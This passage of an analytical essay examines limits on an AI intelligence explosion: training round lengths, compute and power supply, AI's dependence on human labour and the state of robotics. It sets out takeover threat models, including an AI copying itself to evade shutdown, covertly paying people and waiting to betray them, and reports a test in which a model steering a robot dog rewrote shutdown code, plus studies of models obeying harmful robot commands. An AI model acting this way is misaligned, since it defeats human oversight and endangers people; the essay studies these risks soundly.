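The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more careful. It assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and would halve faster as machines joined the community of computer scientists. Computing ability would then become infinite in under five years if a year's budget could initially buy as much of it as the whole human community had, and in more than 21 years if the budget was a hundredth of that. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold increase over about 11 years very likely, and compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity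 to large computers, arriving in a single year.

### How long the rounds take at present

According to Ord, the loops through which AI could improve itself last from seconds to decades. The shortest involves the software that connects a model to its tools. A model can rewrite that software in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the improvements soon run out. Better training methods take months to produce a better model. The longest loop on his list could take decades. It involves designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technology for making advanced chips.

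In March 2025, training a leading model from scratch took about three months, and one to two years passed between one leading model and the next. These figures come from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the organisation presents as a rough research note. Training runs have also been getting longer, whereas singular growth requires them to get shorter. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that their length is multiplied by about 1.4 each year and projects that the longest runs could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. If that trend has held, a run that took three months in early 2025 would take about five in late 2026. The trend is partly a choice, though, because a company could use a more efficient training method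 to finish sooner instead of training a more capable model.

The final training run is only the last stage of a round. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these earlier stages and other research use most of the R&D compute. This doesn't show how long each stage takes, but a company that shortened only the final run would still have to wait for the experiments.

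Forethought's note estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. It starts from a feedback loop in which AI does all the research and the pace of progress doubles with every five doublings of software efficiency. For the whole round to go twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which takes one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles with every six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed, so retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

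A second calculation in the note assumes that AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one typical case, capability reaches infinity after 16 months with retraining and after 5 months without it. If training takes 30 days at the start, the time with retraining falls from 16 months to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

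Ord's theorem implies that these models can reach infinity only because they set no minimum length for a round. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. The figures in months are better read as rough estimates of how soon an acceleration would hit some other limit, though 16 months is still very little time.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also treats long training runs and costly experiments as obstacles that AI researchers might get around. Collecting data could also cause delays. To learn every job in the economy, AI might need records of millions of people doing each one, which could take years or decades to gather. A separate Forethought article describes a thorough search for a data bottleneck and concludes that one probably wouldn't stop the acceleration. The objection seems stronger for physical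 work than for AI research, where a computer can generate and check many of its own examples.

Improvements that need new factories are slower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one to three years as the usual time to build a power plant or a high-tech factory, leaving aside permits, and cites Tesla's Shanghai car factory, built in ten months, as an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. A round of hardware improvement can take longer than that, because the industry can double its sales by expanding many factories at once, using designs and machines that took much longer to develop. Ord warns more generally against confusing the doubling time with the generation time, which is how long each round takes. If each round brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling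 time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

Little is publicly known about generation times at the leading companies. Ord suggests requiring companies to report them, particularly for the initial training on large bodies of data and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. This would be useful because growth rates alone cannot show whether growth is singular. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it looks like the start of singular growth.

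### From acceleration to a ceiling

If the generation time has a floor and each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. The rounds can get no shorter. Growth is steady again, but at a much higher rate.
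4. AI approaches a ceiling, and its capability levels off.

Capability grows faster than exponentially only in the second phase, and for a while that growth could look just like the approach to infinity. The third phase matters most for control because most of the increase in capability could happen then. If each round instead added a fixed amount of capability, growth in the third phase would be linear and much easier to cope with.

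The ceiling in the last phase could have several causes. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and it could not predict every chaotic system or win every game from a bad position. The limits of silicon chips or neural networks might set a lower ceiling, as might a lack of data on subjects that people rarely put into words. A weakness in the AI that started the process might also stall progress earlier. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also predicts that growth will follow an S-shaped curve, slowing well before any singularity.

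A ceiling does little to slow progress until AI gets close to it. In the simplest model of such a curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to AI's level as a share of the ceiling. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting level, AI that was a hundred times better than at the start would still have about 90% of its original growth rate.

Nobody knows how far above human ability the ceiling lies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood, which would leave plenty of room to improve. The estimate assumes that training a model as capable as a person would take about 10²⁹ operations, compared with 10²⁴ for a human brain, so the gap is smaller if less training is enough. Ord's list of possible causes gives no particular reason to expect a ceiling as low as the best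 human experts.

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between errors, for example, becomes infinite when a system stops making errors. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks that METR tests, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

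### A century of progress in a decade

Ord does not think self-improvement is safe just because singular growth is difficult. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring ten years of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not speed up along with the technology, so it would be much like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

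The paper argues that AI is likely to cause such a decade, and it responds to objections like Kelly's. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physics waited for colliders to be built. In slower fields, AI could reanalyse old data, use simulations where these are good enough, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most informative experiments. People and robots could then run many of those experiments at once.

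The paper calculates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. This figure allows for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find. The paper raises it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well. It conservatively projects that AI research effort will grow ten million-fold in the ten years after AI matches the total effort of human researchers, even if training runs stop getting bigger.

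That margin looks enormous, but it depends on extra researchers continuing to find useful work. A footnote models the case where they increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. In that model, the same ten million-fold increase raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, when about 15% would be enough. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the paper concedes that with this included "the case no longer seems clear". Kelly's objection therefore remains serious for technology as a whole.

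The time each round of improvement takes protects people against some kinds of takeover more than others. A new drug has to go through trials and a new robot has to be built, but an AI can practise breaking into computers or writing persuasive messages without waiting for either.

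## How much computing power and electricity it would need

An AI can practise breaking into computers without waiting for laboratory experiments, but it still needs chips and electricity. Sceptics argue that physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do, that the supply of power and chips cannot grow fast enough for runaway AI progress, and that people can cut off the power AI depends on.

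### How far chips are from the physical limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases a bit, which means resetting a stored 0 or 1 without keeping any record of the old value. The minimum depends only on the temperature:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

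Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times the minimum for one bit.

Ordinary chips could never close most of that gap, because an operation involves much more than one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far present chip technology could go. Even a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and each transistor probably has to hold 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably. Charging the wires between the transistors takes more energy still. Their central estimate is that chips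 could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by recovering energy instead of losing it as heat, but they left it out because it would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

The efficiency of leading chips has grown by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years.

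The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so thinking at a human level does not require much power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumed that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. Spread over 18 years, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 9 × 10¹³ per joule. This is about 60 times the efficiency of the H100 and about a third of the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated. The comparison is very rough, because nobody knows how many chip operations it takes to match a brain, but it gives no reason to think that physics would stop AI at or below the human level.

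### Electricity, grid connections and chips

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3%. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised that projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

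The world as a whole can generate this much electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total demand to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. On the lower projection, data centres would add less than half that amount over the whole five years. Bringing a lot of power to one place quickly is much harder.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with 946 MW. Both figures leave out cooling, and the true values could easily be a fifth higher or lower. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

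The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued, the record would be about 3,600 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, has a planned capacity of 2,263 MW, so growth may be about to slow. Companies could get around this by linking sites. In one study, Epoch AI outlined a training run that would use 10,000 MW across a dozen sites.

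The delays come from several industries. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the agency's first report on AI, gives lead times of about five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory chips. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that renewable power projects take one to five years, while transmission lines can take three to five times as long. The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site. These projects need the same scarce turbines, and only about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building.

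The price of electricity is less of an obstacle than the time it takes to get it. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Doubling the price of power would therefore add only about 9% to the total cost, so companies can afford to pay far more than other customers to get electricity sooner. Several Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

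These shortages have not yet stopped very fast growth. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in the two years to September 2026. It also says the bottlenecks make its most aggressive projections for the next few years less likely. This is good evidence against a runaway in which computing hardware doubles every few weeks, but much weaker evidence against one that relies on better software, because new software can run on existing chips without a new grid connection.

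### How many AI workers one site could run

Suppose Colossus 2 used all of its 946 MW to run AI workers, each one a copy of a model that works without a break. The site could support about 95,000 workers if each needed 10 kilowatts, about 950,000 at 1 kilowatt, and about 47 million at 20 watts, which is roughly what a human brain uses. These figures are illustrations, since the companies do not publish how much power an agent in heavy use needs.

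Power alone is a poor guide to how many workers a site can run, because chips differ in efficiency. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*) but needs 170 MW (Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*), 18% as much power. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

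As efficiency improves, the same amount of power can run more workers. The table starts from 10 kilowatts per worker and uses two growth rates, the 40% a year for chips and Tadepalli's estimate that software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. It assumes the workers stay equally capable.

| Source of the gain | Workers now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
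| Better chips | 95,000 | 132,000 | 185,000 |
| Better software | 95,000 | 237,000 | 591,000 |
| Both | 95,000 | 331,000 | 1,160,000 |

Better chips help only after the owner replaces the hardware, which takes time and money. Software improvements work on existing hardware, and they could come faster than in the table if AI sped up research on software efficiency.

In practice, companies use much of the efficiency gain to do harder work. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Ord points out that the standard growth equation, in which AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, describes a "labour explosion", meaning more AI workers rather than smarter ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could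 also do research that makes it more intelligent.

A dangerous group of agents could be small. At 10 kilowatts each, the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack would have needed 12 megawatts, just over 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A group of that size could run even if electricity were too scarce for a workforce of a billion.

### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute

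A million AI researchers might still spend most of their time waiting for experiments, which also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, for running AI and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. All three use the same chips, so if half of Colossus 2's power went to experiments, it could run only half as many AI workers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They used a standard formula from economics:

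F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour from people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort however many researchers there are.

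For example, suppose γ is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and research labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it does not quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

If σ is above 1, an explosion in software requires only that λ exceed β, the condition that followed from the Jones equation. If σ is below 1, the extra AI researchers soon stop helping. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as AI improves that human researchers could set one off without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and the evidence on diminishing returns supports them.

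To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. σ is above 1 if a 1% change in relative prices goes with a change of more than 1% in compute per employee. In this first model, the estimate is 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute quite easily.

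The second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a laboratory has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its largest, so each experiment becomes more expensive as the models grow. Under this assumption, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does not speed up progress.

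The data do not settle whether compute is a bottleneck. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

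Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If results from AI systems a thousandth of the size carried over to the largest ones, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. In the second model, though, a one-off gain of this kind raises the limit but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

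### When software gets ahead of hardware

Compute could also hold AI back after the research is done, if a new system needs more of it than anyone has. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with "physical headroom", the compute available when the software first reaches human level divided by the compute a human-level system needs. He assumes that a superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as a human-level system and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. He stresses that these values are illustrative.

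In the scenario he uses, the software takes 11.8 years to go from human level to superintelligence. With a headroom of 8, there is always enough hardware, so nothing slows down. With a headroom of 2, human-level AI arrives on time but the hardware runs short later. His assumptions imply that superintelligence then takes about 15.6 years instead of 11.8. With a headroom of 0.75, even human-level AI arrives more than a year late.

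The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, far faster than the assumed rate. At the current pace, compute would grow a hundredfold in less than four years, and if there was enough hardware for human-level AI at the start, hardware would not delay an 11.8-year transition.

In Burtsev's fastest scenario, however, the software goes from human level to superintelligence in about five months. Even at the present pace, the stock of chips would grow only about 1.7-fold in that time, so the hardware would cause some delay unless the headroom was already close to 60. With a headroom of 8, the transition would take about two years, and with a headroom of 2, a little over three. His model gives some support to the sceptics on the scenario that alarms people most, provided that superintelligence needs so much more compute. Nobody knows whether it does, and software that reduced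 the requirement would shorten the delay.

### An AI that needs people to keep it running

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article by a member of the University of Surrey's AI institute, points out that AI relies on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains. If people cut the power or disable the cooling, the machine stops in most scenarios. The article argues that a real superintelligence might understand this and see that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating. This argument does not set any limit on how capable AI can become.

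The need for electricity and chips is a strong argument against the film version of a takeover, in which machines wipe out humanity overnight. With nobody to run power stations and mend transformers, most data centres would soon lose power. Even an AI with its own electricity would need replacement chips, which take a worldwide industry to make. Ho and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for around five years, partly because newer chips make older ones obsolete.

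But the argument assumes that the AI would try to keep running, at least as a means to its goals. A sceptic who says that machines will have no interest in survival cannot also rely on that interest to restrain them. A system whose only goal was to finish a narrow task might damage the power grid without considering the consequences for itself. The Live Science article similarly concedes that the systems that should worry people most are incomplete intelligences with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure.

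An AI could also try to escape a shutdown by copying itself to other sites. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half is elsewhere, often in places that are harder to find. An ordinary data centre uses 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA, which is enough to run 1,000 to 2,500 workers at 10 kilowatts each if it has suitable chips. Cutting the power to one large site would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

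However, every copy still needs a machine that somebody owns and pays to run, and a large group of copies would use a noticeable amount of electricity. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%, so the two governments could together shut down most of it if they agreed to. Doing so would cause enormous harm to businesses and public services, which was Warwick's point about the off switch. Data centres can also be physically attacked. The IEA notes that they have already become targets in conflict zones, though this also gives governments a reason to defend them. Spreading copies would therefore make an AI harder to stop, but it would still depend on people.

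An AI would get further with human help. If it had money, it could pay people to maintain its machines, and most of them would not need to know that they were working for an AI. Technicians already maintain data centres as their job, and the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend much more in 2026. The Live Science article itself says that the most likely way for advanced AI to exert control is through influence, by misleading people and manipulating institutions. Such an AI would still risk exposure, because some helpers would become suspicious or change sides. But it would have no reason to destroy the supply chain, and a takeover would not require it to. People could lose power over the future while still working in chip factories and power stations, much as Butler's machines kept people because they needed them.

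The AI's remaining option would be to wait until it no longer needed people. The article says that AI will depend on people "at least for the foreseeable future", which is a statement about present technology. An AI that understood its dependence would have good reason to cooperate until automated factories and repair machines could replace the people it relied on. This would be a patient form of Bostrom's treacherous turn. AI's dependence therefore gives people time, and how much time depends largely on what robots can do.

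## What robots can do, and what harm they have done

An AI could stop depending on people only if machines took over the mining, building and repair work that people do now. The robots of 2026 are a long way from doing that. Robots have already killed people, either by accident or on a person's orders, but there is no well-documented case of a robot pursuing harm of its own accord.

### Accidents at work

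Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in federal records, about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The first American robot-related death, in 1979, involved a typical machine, a robot arm that fetched parts in a car plant. The arm struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

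The total depends on what counts as a robot, and Layne notes that the term has no clear definition. EHS Today reports that government researchers had earlier counted at least 61 deaths over a slightly shorter period. Both totals are far smaller than the roughly 5,000 Americans who die of injuries at work each year.

Injuries are more common but mostly minor. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work. One led to death benefits. About a fifth were for strains and similar injuries that had little to do with how the robot moved, such as those from lifting parts. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped. About three quarters of the claims involved robot arms that shared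 a workspace with people. The decline is good news about conventional robots of this kind, but it is weak evidence about robots controlled by language models, which hardly existed in 2020.

### Weapons that select their own targets

People have also used robots to kill. In July 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb on a remote-controlled robot. Unlike that robot, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval after someone activates it.

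Automated air defences have for decades come close to firing without a human decision, and some have killed the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. A person still gave the order to fire, but the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, which left little time to question the classification. The missile killed both airmen.

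The most disputed case comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked without an operator. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone cannot attack until an operator gives the command. In 2023 the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that its drones had made a small number of attacks without human control. Such claims are hard to check because the wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

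Even if both accounts are true, soldiers launched these weapons to attack an enemy. Too little supervision of such attacks would be a serious problem, but not robot aggression.

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from hitting targets. He soon said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, not a simulation anyone had run. It is similar to Russell's example of a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee.

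### Whether language models refuse to do harm with a robot

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but mostly in conversation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models still refuse when they control a robot. Seven leading models were each given five harmful instructions. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded more ordinary, such as putting a can, which held compressed air, on a burner, or putting a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The table shows how often the models refused in text and in simulation.

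| How the model was used | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| The model, told that it controls a robot, describes its plan in text | 84% |
| The model writes a program for the robot without seeing images | 25% |
| The model sees camera images and moves the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| The model sees camera images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

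The results on a real two-armed robot were similar. Six of the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials where their task was to control the gripper, and three of them refused in 41% of the 252 trials where their task was to set the joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

Poor visual recognition explains part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol usually failed to recognise the doll, and one description was "a bag of pink food". But the models did no better when they had a list of the objects. They refused to put the power bank into water in 68 of 70 samples when given that list in text, but never refused when given it while controlling the gripper. In the 174 real trials in which a model went along with the burner task, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire.

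Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so the doll task is weaker evidence than it sounds. It also drew the most refusals. According to *Inspect Robots* (2026), a paper on the software that ran the tests, four of six models refused it in most trials. Sun and colleagues also used only one wording for each task.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a larger test, found different results for some of the same companies' models. It ran 11,480 episodes with six models on eleven tasks, each pairing a harmless instruction with a hazardous scene. In one, a parent asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of episodes when they answered a question in chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. All of the increase came from three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen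 3.8 27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no trend.

Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. Alt always gave the model the information that revealed the hazard and counted harmful actions, whereas Sun and colleagues counted refusals. A model that neither refuses nor completes the task looks worse by Sun's measure. Still, both tests show that good behaviour in chat does not guarantee good behaviour with a robot. In 73% of Alt's harmful episodes, the model went ahead even though it had pointed out the hazard.

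GPT-6 Astra did much worse in another set-up. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, ran it and two other OpenAI models inside Codex, a programming agent with access to a robot arm. None of the models had special training for robots. They refused no requests, even openly harmful ones such as writing a prohibited slogan. The software around a model can therefore matter as much as the model.

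Older and weaker models have similar problems. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model in one study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025) adds that the models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and 17 of the models broke the rules more than 80% of the time.

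A person asked for the action in all these tests, so the tests are evidence about misuse and carelessness. They are relevant to a takeover mainly because a robot that obeys anyone would also obey another AI.

### A robot dog and its off switch

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test of whether a language model would resist being shut down while steering a robot dog on patrol around a room. The model could see through the dog's camera, and pressing a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would switch the dog off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered, for example by rewriting the part of the program that handled the shutdown. It interfered in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

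Ten trials are too few to show whether the real rate differs from the simulated one. The model resisted through software, as in Palisade's earlier test on maths problems, and did not use the dog's body to keep anyone away from the button. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* explains the resistance in that earlier test as an attempt to finish the task, and the same may be true here. Telling the dog's model to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it in simulation. A manufacturer can largely avoid the problem with a switch that cuts the power directly, out of reach of any program the model can edit.

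### The state of robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number would double about every eight years. About 2 million of them are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 robots for professional services, nearly half of them for moving goods. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to the floor. Someone who hacked one could injure people within its reach, but could not move it elsewhere.

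Humanoid robots are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that humanoids are under pressure to prove their efficiency in real workplaces. One handicap is battery life, which Unitree gives as about two hours for its G1 humanoid. UBTech has shown a humanoid, the Walker S2, that changes its own battery in a few minutes, so short battery life need not stop factory work, but the robot must stay within reach of charged batteries.

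Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that humanoids will soon have useful hands. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objects to training them mainly on videos of people at work. People constantly rely on the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand when they handle things, but videos don't record what those receptors sense. Brooks also warns that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near. They use a lot of energy to stay upright, and if they fall, that energy can go into whoever they land on. The danger grows with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much.

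Recent tests support Brooks in part. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several language models could control a range of robots. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers had to pause the simulation while each model generated commands, because balancing takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced fewer than one. When the models moved a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did much better when they instructed a separate network already trained to move the robot.

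That was in July. By November, Sun and Zhang reported that the best models, again without robot training, scored close to the maximum on real-world tests of picking things up and putting them down. The tests and models differ, so comparing the results does not show how much models improved in four months, but the November result is a reason not to treat July's failures as lasting limits. AI also helps people program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), staff who were not robotics experts programmed a robot dog in about half the time when they could use Claude.

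None of this refutes Brooks's objection about touch. Repair work involves many jobs like threading a cable or finding a loose screw by feel, which depend on touch much more than moving a block with a two-fingered gripper does. But his objection concerns only one way of training humanoid hands, and a factory could use specialised tools instead.

Reliability is another obstacle outside prepared settings. The 96% success rate of Gemini Robotics at Mercedes-Benz amounts to one failure in 25. If a repair took 20 steps, each step succeeded 96% of the time, and nobody corrected failures, the whole repair would succeed only 44% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it would succeed 98% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, unless the mistake has broken something.

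### Why robots learn more slowly than software

An AI that improves a computer program can run a test to see whether the new version works, but a robot has to judge the result through its sensors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. A report that the grasp failed may not show whether the hand was in the wrong place or the object slipped. If the robot wrongly counts a bad grasp as a success, it will learn to repeat it.

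Every attempt also takes robot time and usually some supervision, and a person or another routine then has to put the object back. The gripper wears and its calibration drifts, so a correction that worked last month may stop working. A developer can restore an earlier version of the software but can't undo damage to an object or an injury to a person, so safety limits which experiments a robot can try.

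If each attempt and the reset after it take one minute, a single robot would need 69 days of nonstop work to make 100,000 attempts. A hundred robots would need less than 17 hours, but somebody has to buy, supervise and repair them. More data does not always help either. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that the data that robots collect by themselves often bring modest gains that level off, and can even worsen performance.

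Developers can also train robots in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of them at once and a fall damages nothing. But simulators leave out some physical effects, so the final test still has to use hardware. Once a robot has learned a skill, developers can copy the software to other robots, which they can't do with human apprentices, although the skill may not work on a different body.

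Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense Luo and colleagues use, requires a system to get better at improving its own learning and then use that gain to produce the next one. They found robots that improve with experience and AI agents that revise how a robot is trained, but no physical study they reviewed has yet isolated a gain that came from the recursion itself. Testing is slow because each change to a robot's training needs a round of physical trials to show whether it helped. Each generation of improvement is therefore likely to keep taking longer for robots than for software, even if AI does all the thinking.

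### Robots that build robots

The argument for an industrial explosion applies the idea of self-improvement to factories. Today a company that wants to double its output needs more workers as well as more machines, and workers take about two decades to grow up. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining and building factories, each new robot could help make more. Their number could then grow exponentially without more human workers, even if the robots became no cleverer.

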